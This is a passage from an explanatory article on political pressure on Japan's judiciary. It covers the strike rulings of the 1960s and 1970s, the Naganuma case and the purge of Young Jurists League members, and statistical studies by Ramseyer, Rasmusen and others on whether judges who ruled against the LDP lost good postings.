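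In the late 1960s the Supreme Court itself began to rule against the government in cases about strikes by public employees. The law banned these strikes and made it a crime to organize them. In October 1966 the court heard the case of postal union officials who had persuaded workers at Tokyo's central post office to leave their jobs for a rally. By eight votes to four, it held that the constitution's guarantee of workers' rights covered public employees and that the state could punish strikers only as far as strictly necessary. In April 1969 it used similar reasoning to clear leaders of the Tokyo teachers' union, who had organized a one-day walkout.

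LDP politicians complained that the courts had become biased toward the left. Justice Minister Kichinosuke Saigo said in the spring of 1969 that the government could not touch the courts but that some kind of brake had become necessary. After the teachers' case, the party announced a committee to study the courts. In response, Seiichi Kishi, the Secretary General of the Supreme Court, publicly warned against interference in judgments.

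The court had won a similar dispute in 1948. A committee of the upper house of parliament had begun reviewing criminal cases in which it thought judges had been too lenient, concentrating on the Urawa case. The justices protested that no other state body could interfere with the judicial power, and the committee gave up. According to Haley, parliament has never tried this again.

A prime minister who disliked the court's rulings could legally change them by appointing different justices. In January 1969 the cabinet of Prime Minister Eisaku Sato made Kazuto Ishida Chief Justice. Ishida was a career judge who had run the Secretariat before he joined the Supreme Court in 1963. He had dissented in the postal case, so his opposition to the court's new line on strikes was public. But the appointment came before the teachers' ruling and the party's loudest complaints, so it cannot have been a response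 to them. If senior judges in practice pick each new Chief Justice, as Haley maintains, Sato merely accepted a conservative they had already chosen.

The court reversed itself under Ishida. In April 1973 it upheld the convictions of union leaders at the agriculture ministry who in 1958 had called on staff to join a protest during working hours. The majority held that parliament could ban all strikes by public employees and punish the people who organized them. It reasoned that these employees serve the whole nation, that parliament rather than an employer sets their pay, and that they have a personnel authority to protect their interests. Eight of the fifteen justices supported this reasoning. Five of the other seven objected that so narrow a majority should not overturn such a recent precedent. The court overruled its decision on teachers in 1976 and its decision on postal workers in 1977.

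Changes in the court's membership account for most of this. Five of the eight justices in the 1973 majority had joined after the teachers' case, all appointed by Sato's cabinets. They included a prosecutor, a former ambassador to Washington, and Kishi, the Secretary General who had warned the LDP not to interfere. Ishida was also in the majority, less than a month before he retired.

Sato's cabinets also appointed several of the seven justices on the other side, including Kotaro Irokawa, who alone voted to acquit, so it would be too simple to say that Sato packed the court. If he was trying to produce a particular ruling on strikes, he nearly failed. Because justices retire so often, the court changed course without anyone having to threaten a sitting member.

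### Naganuma and the Hiraga letter

While the Supreme Court was dealing with strikes, a second case about Article 9 reached a district court. The government planned a missile base for the Self-Defense Forces near Naganuma, a town in Hokkaido, northern Japan. The site lay in a forest protected because it held back water, so the agriculture minister lifted the protection. Nearly 200 residents sued. They argued that the minister could lift the protection only in the public interest, and that a base for unconstitutional armed forces could not be in the public interest.

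The case went to a panel of the Sapporo District Court under Judge Shigeo Fukushima, a member of the Young Jurists League. Ramseyer and Rasmusen explain that most district courts assign cases more or less at random to prevent corruption, so there is no reason to think that Fukushima sought this one or that anyone picked him for it.

On August 14, 1969, Kenta Hiraga, the chief judge of the Sapporo court, sent Fukushima a letter about the residents' request to suspend the minister's order. Hiraga presented it as advice from an older colleague. He urged Fukushima to respect the government's judgment and leave the order in force. Fukushima suspended the order eight days later.

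Newspapers learned of the letter in September, and the judiciary at first treated it as a clear breach of the rules. The judges of the Sapporo court met and reprimanded their chief. The Supreme Court also reprimanded him and moved him to the Tokyo High Court as an ordinary judge, a step down from running a court.

Over the following year the pressure shifted to Fukushima. The Sapporo High Court overturned his suspension order in January 1970. In April the government's lawyers asked the courts to take him off the case because he belonged to the League, and the courts refused. In October the Judges Indictment Committee, made up of members of parliament who decide whether to begin impeachment, ruled on complaints against both men. It took no action against Hiraga. It found that Fukushima had committed an impeachable offense by helping to make the letter public, but it suspended the proceedings.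 The Sapporo High Court then reprimanded Fukushima too.

By Haley's count, this committee considered 8,928 complaints between 1948 and 2002 and found grounds for impeachment in only 12 cases. Haley also describes the 1948 inquiry as the only open attempt by either political branch to influence the courts. The committee's decision about Fukushima is hard to reconcile with that description, because politicians treated the judge who received improper advice more harshly than the one who gave it.

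### The Young Jurists League

Lawyers and scholars founded the League in 1954 to defend the new constitution, including Article 9. Its members ranged from moderate progressives to the radical left, and many observers considered it a Communist Party affiliate. Haley estimates that about 230 younger judges had joined by 1971, many of them in the late 1960s, when radical student movements were at their height.

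In 1969 Zenbosha, an anti-communist publisher, printed a roster of the League's members in a book whose title means roughly "fearsome trials". Ramseyer and Rasmusen later used the roster to compare members' careers with those of other judges.

The Supreme Court had no rule against joining the League. The Court Act forbids judges to take an active part in politics, but it does not forbid them to belong to a lawyers' association. The Secretariat therefore relied on persuasion. Early in 1970 a group of assistant judges who worked in the Secretariat resigned from the League together. In April, Secretary General Kishi announced that judges should avoid joining organizations with a political color. In May, Ishida told reporters that extreme militarists, anarchists and avowed communists were not suited to be judges.

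The Secretariat's campaign reached every member of the League, including judges who mostly handled divorces and traffic accidents. There was a respectable argument for it. People who appear in court have to believe that the judge has an open mind, and a judge in the League had joined a group with a firm position on Article 9, the question in Naganuma. But the government could instead have raised that objection in each case, as it did with Fukushima, and left the courts to rule on it.

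In the spring of 1971 the pressure escalated to punishment when the Supreme Court rejected seven graduates of the national training institute who had applied to become assistant judges. Six of them belonged to the League. At the institute's closing ceremony Tokuo Sakaguchi, a trainee, asked that the rejected graduates be allowed to speak. The court expelled him and did not readmit him until 1973.

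The same spring, Yasuaki Miyamoto, an assistant judge in Kumamoto and a member of the League, reached the end of his first ten-year term. (He was no relation of the Miyamoto in the Sunagawa case.) The Secretariat left him off the list of judges for the cabinet to reappoint. The cabinet approved everyone on the list, as usual, and Miyamoto lost his place as a career judge. The Secretariat gave no reason, and the law did not require one.

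His is the only known case in which the Secretariat appears to have refused reappointment because of a judge's politics. He was one of some 230 League members, but after the refusal every assistant judge in the League knew that reappointment at the end of a ten-year term was not assured. Haley writes that other members "simply did not advance professionally". Some were moved to minor posts in remote places, replacing younger judges who were moving up, and quietly resigned.

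Haley, who usually defends the Secretariat, calls these events a purge. He attributes it to senior judges who had watched student radicals enter the legal profession and feared their influence on the courts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen see the same judges as serving the LDP.

### Fukushima's ruling and his later career

On September 7, 1973, Fukushima and his two colleagues ruled in their final judgment in the Naganuma case that the Self-Defense Forces were unconstitutional. No Japanese court had done so before. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that administrative law offered several ways to avoid the constitutional question, but Fukushima used none of them.

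The Sapporo High Court reversed the ruling in 1976. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1982, holding that the residents no longer had a legal interest in the case because the government had built other works to protect them from floods. It thus avoided deciding whether the armed forces were constitutional.

After the ruling the Secretariat moved Fukushima to Tokyo for a few years and then to family courts in small provincial cities. By 1989 he had spent 12 years in a row in such courts. He wrote an article in a national newspaper accusing the Secretariat of blocking his career, and resigned at 59.

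Fukushima's two colleagues had better careers. Takao Inamori remained a judge until compulsory retirement in 1996, and Haley rates his postings after 1973 as average to good. Tatsuki Inada, who was still a judge at 57 when Haley was writing, had also had reasonable posts. They may have escaped punishment because one of them had voted against Fukushima, or because the Secretariat held the presiding judge responsible for the ruling. Perhaps the ruling affected Fukushima's career less than he believed.

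### What a few careers can prove

Fukushima's career looks like that of a judge who suffered for a ruling, but a poor judge who had once handled a famous case could have had a similar career. Ramseyer and Rasmusen believe that politics did damage judges' careers, but they say the left's stories about individual judges never proved it. Defenders of the courts could always blame "bad judgment, low IQ, or random bad luck". Answering them requires comparing Fukushima with judges of similar ability and seniority who ruled for the government in such cases.

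Even if Fukushima was clearly punished for his Naganuma ruling, it might have been for defying precedent rather than the LDP. Haley notes that the ruling conflicted with the reasoning of all fifteen justices in Sunagawa, and he doubts that Fukushima expected the Supreme Court to agree with it.

The records provide much stronger evidence of the pressure itself. Hiraga put his advice in writing, and the Supreme Court reprimanded him for it. Kishi and Ishida made their warnings in public, and Miyamoto's name was missing from the list. Identifiable senior judges were responsible for all of these acts, and the evidence for them doesn't depend on guessing why someone received a dull posting.

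These records are weak evidence of how common such pressure was. The public knows about Hiraga's letter because Fukushima ignored it and it then leaked. A judge who took the same advice would have had no reason to mention it, and his ruling would have looked like any other decision in the government's favor. The famous cases could be almost the only ones, or just the few in which a judge refused to comply. They also come from an unusually tense period. In 1968 alone, according to Ramseyer and Rasmusen, fighting among Japan's radical groups injured 1,100 people and killed two.

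The foreign minister heard the ambassador's demand for a direct appeal, LDP leaders publicly attacked the courts, Sato's cabinets appointed justices, and members of parliament criticized Fukushima. But no document from these years shows a politician telling the Secretariat to refuse to reappoint Miyamoto or to send Fukushima to the provinces. LDP leaders and senior judges both disliked the League, so the judges had enough reason to act against it without being asked.

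## Career statistics: did unwelcome rulings cost judges good posts?

Ramseyer and Rasmusen collected data on the careers and rulings of several hundred judges from the years before 1993 to find out whether careers like Shigeo Fukushima's reflected punishment. They compared the later careers of judges who had ruled against the LDP with those of similar judges who had not. They conclude that judges' careers suffered after rulings against the LDP in politically charged cases, but generally not after rulings against the government in routine cases. Few judges defied the LDP on an issue it cared about, so the finding on politically charged cases rests on much smaller numbers than the finding on routine ones.

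### How the comparison works

The studies depend on a Japanese directory, *Zen saibankan keireki soran*, which lists every post of every judge who trained after the Second World War. Ramseyer and Rasmusen combined it with databases of published opinions and the 1969 roster of Young Jurists League members. In 2021 many historians challenged the evidence behind a separate article by Ramseyer, on women in Japanese military brothels during the war. But Ramseyer and Rasmusen have posted their data and code for the work on judges, so anyone can check it.

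In most of the studies, they compare the ten years before a ruling with the ten years after it. In their 2001 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen count three kinds of post as good jobs: chief judge, supervising judge (*sokatsu*, a post with some responsibility for personnel) and other administrative work. Bad jobs are those in branch offices, except the one at Hachioji in suburban Tokyo, which judges did not mind. Most posts are neither good nor bad. The equation has this form:

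Share of the next ten years in good (or bad) jobs = *a* + *b* × Ruling + *c* × Controls + error

In the simplest case, Ruling is 1 for a judge who ruled against the LDP and 0 for one who did not. Then *b* is the difference in outcome associated with ruling against the LDP when the controls are equal.

The controls, which stand in for ability, effort and politics, include the judge's university, League membership, years of experience, published opinions per year, and whether his first post was at the Tokyo District Court. Ramseyer and Rasmusen also estimate from each judge's age how often he failed the training institute's entrance examination. So few candidates passed that someone who got in on the first or second try was probably very able.

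The most important control is the judge's record over the previous ten years. If the Secretariat already thought poorly of a judge, for reasons no outsider can measure, this should show in the judge's earlier postings. The equation therefore distinguishes careers that got worse after a ruling from those that were bad all along.

This works less well for younger judges. Half the judges in the armed-forces cases had 11 years of experience or less, while the typical judge who joined in the 1960s waited 21 years for a first supervising post. After 11 years, even judges whose later careers would differ greatly might all have had no good jobs yet.

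Ramseyer and Rasmusen treat a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. Their 2001 article uses a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the direction they predicted. This is defensible because their theory predicted a penalty, but a one-tailed test is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test, which several of their main results would fail.

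### What the Secretariat rewarded

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's 1997 article covers all 276 judges who joined the courts between 1961 and 1965 and were still serving in 1990. Most of its findings have nothing to do with politics. The best first postings went to the youngest recruits and to graduates of the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University. Twenty years later, the judges in the best posts and cities tended to be those who had published the most opinions and those who had started in Tokyo.

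Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that a University of Tokyo degree mattered only for a judge's first posting. Critics had long suspected that the university's graduates helped one another get promoted, but if so, the degree should have mattered more as a judge's classmates gained power. The study also found no evidence that the Secretariat preferred judges who persuaded the parties to settle, since the judges who wrote the most opinions did best.

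League membership made no difference to judges' first postings, probably because the Secretariat did not yet know who belonged. By the 1980s, members held somewhat less prestigious posts than non-members of similar ability, and the difference was just significant at the 5 percent level. But members were no less likely than non-members to work in Tokyo or Osaka.

The estimated penalty for belonging to the League was small. Ramseyer and Rasmusen illustrate it with Takeo Wada, a fairly typical judge who was not a member. They rated judges' posts in the 1980s on a scale from 0 (at least three years in branch offices and nothing better) to 3 (at least three years of administrative work). Their equation predicts an average rating of 1.84 for a judge like Wada. If he had been a member, the prediction would have been 1.63, and his most likely rating would still have been 2.

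A simple comparison of members with non-members shows no gap. The penalty appears only after adjusting for the age at which judges passed the entrance examination. Members tended to pass it younger, which suggests that they were abler than their colleagues and should have done better. This inference is reasonable, but the finding depends on it.

League members in this group did not resign in unusual numbers either. Of the 97 judges who resigned before 1990, 32 percent belonged to the League, compared with 35 percent of those who stayed. Haley describes members who went to remote posts and quietly resigned. Some surely did, but too few of these recruits did so to raise the League's share of resignations.

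### The ban on door-to-door canvassing

Section 138 of Japan's election law bans candidates and their supporters from going door to door to ask for votes. The ban helps incumbents, who get free news coverage, while challengers have to find other ways to become known. The LDP had the most incumbents and supported the ban. Many opposition leaders opposed it, and Communist candidates challenged it in court. A few lower-court judges agreed that it violated the constitution's guarantee of free expression.

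Critics of the Secretariat often cited these judges' careers. Haruhiko Abe held the ban unconstitutional in 1968, and by 1990 he had spent 11 years in branch offices. Masato Hirayu did the same in 1979 and had spent 8 years in them by 1990, which put him in the bottom 8 percent of the judges who started with him. The average for judges who joined in 1965 was just under four years. The totals for Abe and Hirayu cover their whole careers, so some of those years may have come before the rulings.

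Ramseyer and Rasmusen chose the canvassing cases for a systematic test because the parties disagreed about the ban. A judge who struck it down hurt the LDP and helped its opponents, whereas a ruling against the tax office annoys whichever party is in government. The two researchers found 37 lower-court judges who had upheld the ban and 9 who had struck it down.

| | Upheld the ban (37 judges) | Struck it down (9 judges) |
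|---|---|---|
| League members | 14% | 56% |
| Share of time in branch offices, ten years before | 14% | 24% |
| Share of time in branch offices, ten years after | 10% | 50% |
| Share of time as supervising judge, ten years before | 12% | 0% |
| Share of time as supervising judge, ten years after | 28% | 3% |

The nine judges were already behind the other group when they ruled. None had spent even half of the previous decade in a big city. They then fell further behind, as their average time in branch offices doubled while the other group's fell slightly. With earlier postings and productivity held constant, striking down the ban was associated with more time in branch offices (significant at the 1 percent level) and less time as a supervising judge (significant only at the 8 percent level).

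There are two reasons to be cautious. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found no significant effect on their broader ratings of either posts or cities. The nine judges' average rating for posts even rose, from 0.44 to 1.56, which is hard to reconcile with five years in branch offices. Ramseyer and Rasmusen suggest that careers which start so low can do little but improve.

The other reason is that the equation behind these results does not control for membership in the League. Five of the nine judges who struck down the ban were members, against about five of the 37 who upheld it. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's figures indicate that members' careers suffered however they ruled. Some of the apparent penalty for canvassing rulings may therefore have been a penalty for joining, particularly for a judge like Abe, who ruled shortly before the Secretariat began its campaign against the League. This would still be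 punishment for politics, but a judge could not have avoided it by upholding the ban.

### Armed forces, election districts and injunctions

In their 2001 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen studied three more kinds of dispute. One was over whether the Self-Defense Forces and the American bases were constitutional. They found 25 district-court opinions on this issue, only three of which went against the government. After they dropped judges for whom they had too little information, 47 remained, five of whom had joined a ruling of unconstitutionality.

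Judges also ruled on how election districts were drawn. As farm families moved to the cities, the old districts gave rural voters more and more seats per head. The LDP depended on the rural vote, so it delayed changing the districts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that the party's leaders later decided its future lay with urban voters, though many rural members resisted because they stood to lose their seats. On this account, the leaders welcomed rulings against the old districts by the mid-1980s, so the Secretariat would have punished judges for such rulings only before then. The sample consists of 89 judges, most of them senior because challenges to elections usually start in the high courts.

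The third concerned preliminary injunctions, which stop the government from carrying out a decision until a court has ruled on whether it was lawful. Fukushima's suspension order in the Naganuma case had this effect. LDP leaders could stop a national ministry's policy themselves if they disliked it, so an injunction against a ministry blocked a policy they had let stand. Injunctions against cities mattered less to them, especially since the party was losing its hold on local government. By 1975 only 12.5 percent of mayors had run on a purely LDP ticket. Ramseyer and Rasmusen collected the published cases from 1961 to 1970. Of the 130 judges involved, 42 had granted at least one injunction against the national government.

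The table shows the estimated change in the share of the next ten years that a judge spent in each kind of job, where 1 means the whole decade. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test.

| Ruling | Good jobs | Bad jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces or bases unconstitutional | −0.40* | −0.03 |
| National election districts unlawful, before 1984 | −0.24 | +0.61* |
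| National election districts unlawful, 1984 or later | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Each injunction granted against the national government | −0.12* | −0.04 |
| Each injunction refused against the national government | +0.08* | −0.13* |
| Each injunction granted against a local government | 0.00 | +0.05 |

These figures are upper limits on the effect for an average judge. Many judges spent none of the decade in good jobs or none of it in branch offices, and a share cannot fall below zero, so the statistical method (tobit regression) estimates an underlying tendency that actual postings only partly reflect. A ruling that the armed forces were unconstitutional was therefore associated with up to four fewer years in good jobs. The figure of 0.61 for election districts overstates the effect more, because about three-quarters of the judges in that sample spent no time in a branch office afterward.

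All the significant results fit the theory, but each has a weakness. The armed-forces result is based on five judges. It remains significant when Ramseyer and Rasmusen drop the three worst-fitting observations, but not in one of their two alternative forms of the equation. It would also not be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-tailed test.

Only seven judges ruled against the old election-district boundaries before the mid-1980s. Two of them did so before 1974, and their careers suffered far more than the equation would otherwise predict. Ramseyer and Rasmusen decline to draw conclusions from two judges, but these two are among the seven and may account for much of the result for that group. When they ignore the date of the ruling, the average effect over the whole period is almost exactly zero. The evidence for a penalty therefore depends on splitting the period at the point implied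 by their account of LDP strategy.

The injunction cases are more persuasive in one respect, because they involve more judges. Refusing to block a national ministry helped a judge's career on both measures. The evidence that granting an injunction hurt is weaker, since the effect appears only in the measure of good jobs and only in a one-tailed test. Ramseyer and Rasmusen emphasize the contrast between national and local government, which a generally timid Secretariat would not explain. But the national and local estimates differ by only 0.12, and each is uncertain by more than 0.05, so the gap could easily be chance.

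Judges seem to have become more reluctant to grant injunctions. The courts published 20 opinions granting them between 1971 and 1980, and 17 in the next 17 years. Ramseyer and Rasmusen consider this reluctance a sensible response to the risk.

### Ordinary cases: taxes and crime

The tax office won 94 percent of the 154 civil tax suits that district courts decided in 1994, and some Japanese observers thought the courts were rigged. *Why the Japanese Taxpayer Always Loses* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen 1999) reports that judges who ruled for taxpayers did no worse in their later careers. Judges did suffer if a higher court reversed their rulings, whichever side had won. These findings suggest that the Secretariat did not simply want the government to win.

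A draft of the article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1998), describes the two samples. One contains 179 judges who published a tax opinion in 1976 or 1979, about a third of whom had ruled at least partly for a taxpayer. The other contains 284 judges whose tax rulings went to appeal between 1975 and 1984. Judges who ruled for a taxpayer and were upheld on appeal were less likely than average to end up in a branch office.

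Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the tax results fit their theory. If taxpayers' suits alert the party to misconduct by officials, the party would want fair judges for routine complaints and obedient ones for a few political questions. The results are just as consistent with a Secretariat that wanted judges to apply the law as the Supreme Court understood it.

These results also conflict somewhat with another test in the 1997 article. Ramseyer and Rasmusen counted every published ruling against the government in tax, labor, administrative and criminal cases by 54 judges who joined the courts in 1965. Judges with more such rulings between 1975 and 1984 worked in less attractive cities in the 1980s, a result significant at the 1 percent level, but the number of rulings had no clear effect on the rank of their posts. When Ramseyer and Rasmusen instead compared judges who had made any such ruling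 with those who had made none, they found a possible effect on rank and none on location. Rulings from the judges' first ten years had no significant effect on either. They call the pattern a puzzle. The test was most likely too crude to show much, since it covered only 54 judges and most of the cases had no political content.

Japan's high conviction rate raised a similar suspicion about criminal courts. In 1994, district courts convicted 49,598 of 49,643 defendants. Most defendants confess, but even among the 3,648 who did not, only 45 went free. In *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?* (2001), Ramseyer and Rasmusen asked whether judges convicted people to protect their careers. They examined 321 judges who had published a criminal opinion in 1976 or 1979 and found that those who acquitted defendants had worse careers afterward.

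In a July 2000 revision, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2000) found that a judge who acquitted someone while sitting alone spent an extra year and a half in branch offices over the next decade. If a higher court reversed an acquittal, the judge spent an extra three years there. Judges whose convictions were overturned suffered no significant penalty.

In an earlier summary on their web page *Ramseyer-Rasmusen Judicial Independence Book* (2006), Ramseyer and Rasmusen took this as evidence that judges' incentives were skewed toward convicting. They changed their minds after looking more closely at the acquittals. Judges almost never suffered for finding that prosecutors had charged the wrong person. The penalties fell on judges who had acquitted because of how they read a statute or the constitution, often in politically charged cases. Ramseyer and Rasmusen now think conviction rates are high mainly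 because prosecutors have so few staff that they bring only strong cases.

The average penalty for acquittals was real, but the obvious explanation for it was wrong, and this was not apparent from the numbers alone. In the armed-forces and canvassing studies, too, a penalty associated with ruling against the LDP might have another cause that the equation does not separate out.

### Did League members wait longer for promotion?

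Judges' individual salaries are confidential, so Ramseyer and Rasmusen could not check directly whether the Secretariat delayed raises for League members. Instead, they used the time a judge waited to become a supervising judge as a rough measure of how fast the judge's pay had risen, because according to some observers, a judge had to reach the third step on the pay scale before getting that post.

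In the 2001 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen applied this measure to 501 judges who joined the judiciary between 1959 and 1968, about 140 of them League members. Members waited an average of 0.9 years longer than other judges, and the typical wait was nearly 22 years. The difference was statistically significant in a one-tailed test but disappeared when they used logarithms, which give less weight to very long waits. They suggest that a few members with very long delays may have produced the whole effect.

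The wait is difficult to measure because many judges never got the post. Ramseyer and Rasmusen left out 164 judges who quit or died without getting it in their first 20 or so years of service. They kept another 83 who left without it later, but treated the date of leaving as the date of promotion. About a sixth of the "promotions" in the data were therefore resignations or deaths. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that this made discrimination harder to find, because League members were overrepresented among the 83 and the method made those judges look more successful than they were.

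Fukumoto and Masuyama (2015), in *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered*, reject this approach. They re-analyzed a corrected version of the data used in Ramseyer and Rasmusen's book *Measuring Judicial Independence* (2003), which grew out of the articles. They mainly used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial.

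Suppose, for example, that a judge resigns after 18 years without becoming a supervising judge. Nobody can know when the promotion would have come, only that it did not come in those 18 years. Survival analysis uses that information. For each year, it calculates the fraction of judges still serving and still waiting who receive the post. The judge counts among those waiting for 18 years and then drops out of the calculation. Leaving the judge out entirely would discard those 18 years of information, and recording a promotion in year 18 would be false. A young judge who is still waiting when the data end counts in the same way as the one who resigned.

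The opposite problem arises when the data include only judges who have already lasted a certain time. Those who left earlier are missing, so the remaining judges are not typical of everyone who started. Fukumoto and Masuyama correct for this too, by counting a judge as waiting only from the point when the data could have recorded a promotion.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen also assumed that every judge would eventually get the post. Fukumoto and Masuyama think some never would, however long they stayed. If two groups are promoted equally fast but one contains more judges who will never be promoted, a single average wait doesn't separate the speed of promotion from the chance of it. They therefore estimate separately whether a judge ever gets the post and how long it takes those who do.

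They also use matching, which pairs League members with non-members of similar background before comparing them. Matching relies less on assumptions than an ordinary regression, which can compare people who have little in common by assuming, for example, that each failed examination has the same effect on everyone.

With these changes, Fukumoto and Masuyama find that the Secretariat did not discriminate against leftist judges in the timing of promotion. This removes most of the support for the claim about pay, which had been weak from the start. Their finding concerns how long judges waited for the post, not their chance of ever getting it. It also does not test the studies of particular rulings, which track where judges went over the following ten years, or the 1997 estimate that League members held slightly lower posts in the 1980s. But those studies use the same directory, and several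 of their results were no stronger than the one that disappeared with these changes.

### Reversal or politics

Political punishment is hardest to separate from the ordinary career damage of being overruled. Higher courts reversed both the Sunagawa acquittals and Fukushima's Naganuma judgment. Reversal also led to worse posts in tax cases, which involved no politics. Judges who held the armed forces unconstitutional might have done just as badly if they had made equally bold mistakes in income tax cases.

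Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that reversals cannot explain the injunction results, because higher courts reversed only five of those orders. This is their best evidence against that explanation, although the career penalty for granting an injunction was barely statistically significant. For election districts, they found that judges' careers suffered when the Supreme Court reversed a ruling against the boundaries, but not when it reversed a ruling upholding them. But the second group contained only about one judge, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

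The criminal study shows a larger contrast. Judges whose acquittals were reversed spent three more years in branch offices, while reversed convictions had no significant effect. But the two kinds of reversal may have differed in seriousness. Ramseyer and Rasmusen counted a conviction as reversed even if the higher court only reduced the sentence, which need not suggest that the trial judge had misunderstood the law.

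Secret dissents make any true penalty harder to detect in the data. A judge who voted for the government but was outvoted counts as having ruled against it. The Secretariat could probably find out how the panel had voted and spare that judge. If it did, the averages understate any penalty for judges who did defy the LDP.

Punishment is also harder to measure when it works, because judges who expect to suffer for a ruling are less likely to make it. Those who make it anyway may be unusual in other ways, such as being stubborn or close to leaving the bench. Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that most of the rulings in their data date from the 1960s and 1970s, before judges could be sure of the consequences, and that some judges would have ruled as they did regardless. This makes the estimates more believable for those two decades but less informative about the 1980s, when hardly any judges still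 risked such rulings.

Even a clear political penalty would not show that the LDP was behind it. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point to the timing of the election-district cases. They argue that senior judges who disliked interfering in politics would have objected to such rulings in every period, whereas the Secretariat appears to have stopped objecting when the party's leaders did. But the Supreme Court also changed its position. It held the national districts unconstitutional in a case that had reached the Tokyo High Court in 1974, because some votes counted about five times as much as others, and it did so again in 1985. A judge who struck down the districts after that was following the Supreme Court, so a Secretariat that cared only about obedience to the justices would have stopped punishing such rulings at about the same time.

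Ramseyer and Rasmusen believe that the justices themselves were helping LDP leaders, who needed a reason to make their rural members accept new districts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen later found surprisingly little change in how the courts promoted judges after the party lost power in 1993. This could mean either that the LDP kept its influence after its defeat or that the Secretariat had been following its own preferences. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about who selected the justices and what politicians knew about them, which a directory of judges' postings does not contain.

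## Appointment records and testimony: do politicians or senior judges control the courts?

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's argument depends on cabinets actually choosing the Supreme Court's justices, while Haley believes cabinets only approve the names senior judges give them. Some individual appointments support each view. At least once, an LDP cabinet rejected the Chief Justice's candidate, probably for political reasons. In the same period, a Chief Justice made two prime ministers give up a candidate of their own.

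### Haley's case for a self-governing judiciary

Haley relies mainly on how predictable the appointments are. By custom, each legal profession holds a fixed number of seats. The researcher Shunsuke Sato reports in *Cabinet rejection of Supreme Court candidates in Japan* (2025) that since 1972, six seats have gone to career judges, four to practicing lawyers, two to prosecutors, two to other officials and one to a law professor. When a justice retires, someone from the same profession normally takes the seat.

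Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe the same custom and call each succession a "line". In one line, a judge named Eriguchi joined the Court in 1973, and four presidents of the Tokyo High Court succeeded him in turn. In 1988 a judge took a prosecutor's seat, and three months later the prime minister gave the next vacancy to a prosecutor. The custom continued when other parties led the government, and Ramseyer (2009) finds that non-LDP prime ministers did not appoint justices with different policy preferences.

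Each profession has few likely candidates. Haley counts 48 career judges who joined the Court between 1947 and 2002, and 43 of them were president of one of four high courts when appointed. About half of the 39 lawyers had been presidents or vice presidents of a bar association. Each profession therefore narrows the cabinet's choice in advance by picking its own leaders. Around 2003 Haley named Justice Tokuji Izumi, a former career judge, Secretariat official and high court president, as the most likely next Chief Justice. Niro Shimada, who had the same background, was appointed instead in 2006.

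Haley's best evidence is a visit that Chief Justice Kyoichi Yaguchi made to Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu late in 1989, about two months before Yaguchi was due to be replaced. Yaguchi told Kaifu that the judiciary had chosen Ryohachi Kusaba as its next head, and Kaifu did not object. An official later told Mainichi newspaper reporters that the government had no means of assessing the candidates, and said of the Court's leaders, "We trust their judgment." Haley reports that every Chief Justice since 1962 has been chosen in a similar way. The Japan Times editorial *Change at the top court's helm* (2014) also described cabinets as essentially following the outgoing Chief Justice's recommendation.

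Haley adds that no politician has ever joined the Court. Kotaro Tanaka is an exception. He was in the upper house when he became Chief Justice in 1950, though he was also a legal scholar, and the LDP did not yet exist.

Haley thinks politicians stay out of the courts' affairs because the public trusts judges and does not trust politicians. In a 1995 poll by the Yomiuri newspaper, trust in the courts was about five times as high as trust in parliament, and the prime minister came last. A government that openly interfered would lose votes. Haley accepts that the cabinet's power to appoint judges affects how the courts behave, because senior judges know they could lose their autonomy after a scandal. He thinks this makes them police their colleagues more strictly, to keep the public's confidence rather than to please the LDP.

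### Why a quiet appointment proves little

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's comparison with a butler, who needs no orders because he knows what his master wants, applies to Yaguchi's visit. If the judges had expected Kaifu to refuse their favorite, they would have done better to offer their next choice, and Kaifu would have had nothing to object to. The meeting would have gone the same way if Kaifu had no interest in who ran the courts. Since the record would contain one name and no argument in either case, telling the two apart requires knowing which candidates the judges chose not to propose.

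Haley calls this theory "nearly tautological" and points out that Ramseyer and Rasmusen offer no evidence of a politician intervening in any judge's appointment, posting or promotion between 1959 and 1989. He wants cases in which the LDP's wishes differed from those of senior judges and the public. He argues that the ban on door-to-door canvassing is not such a case, because most voters probably didn't want politicians at their doors either, and the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld the ban. He would not dispute the finding about judges' careers if it referred to "senior judges and most Japanese" instead of the LDP.

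This is a reasonable demand, and the history of Supreme Court appointments can partly meet it. If a cabinet refused the Court's candidate for political reasons, the prime minister had a real veto. If the Court dropped someone because it expected a refusal, senior judges were anticipating the party's wishes. But if a prime minister wanted someone and the Chief Justice stopped him, the judges had power of their own. Haley himself suggests looking at the lawyers' seats, where he thinks someone might find evidence of political control. The bar has a long history of progressive politics and is less united than the judges or the prosecutors, so it puts forward more candidates and leaves more room for choice.

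### Candidates whom cabinets refused

Shunsuke Sato, who did much of this work, used newspapers, memoirs and information from lawyers to examine 195 appointments made between 1949 and 2024. In 21 of them, the cabinet rejected a candidate recommended by the Supreme Court, the prosecutors or the Japan Federation of Bar Associations, to which all practicing lawyers belong. In another four, it overrode an objection. These 25 cases are at least about 13 percent of appointments, since other refusals may have left no record. Twenty of them date from before June 1973, and only two came after January 1980.

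Many of the disputes were about how many seats each profession should have, or about age and seniority, and had little to do with parties. In 1956 the Secretary General visited Kenichi Okuno, a legal official in parliament who was about to become a justice, and asked him to decline because he was too young. Okuno, who was 58, refused, and the cabinet appointed him.

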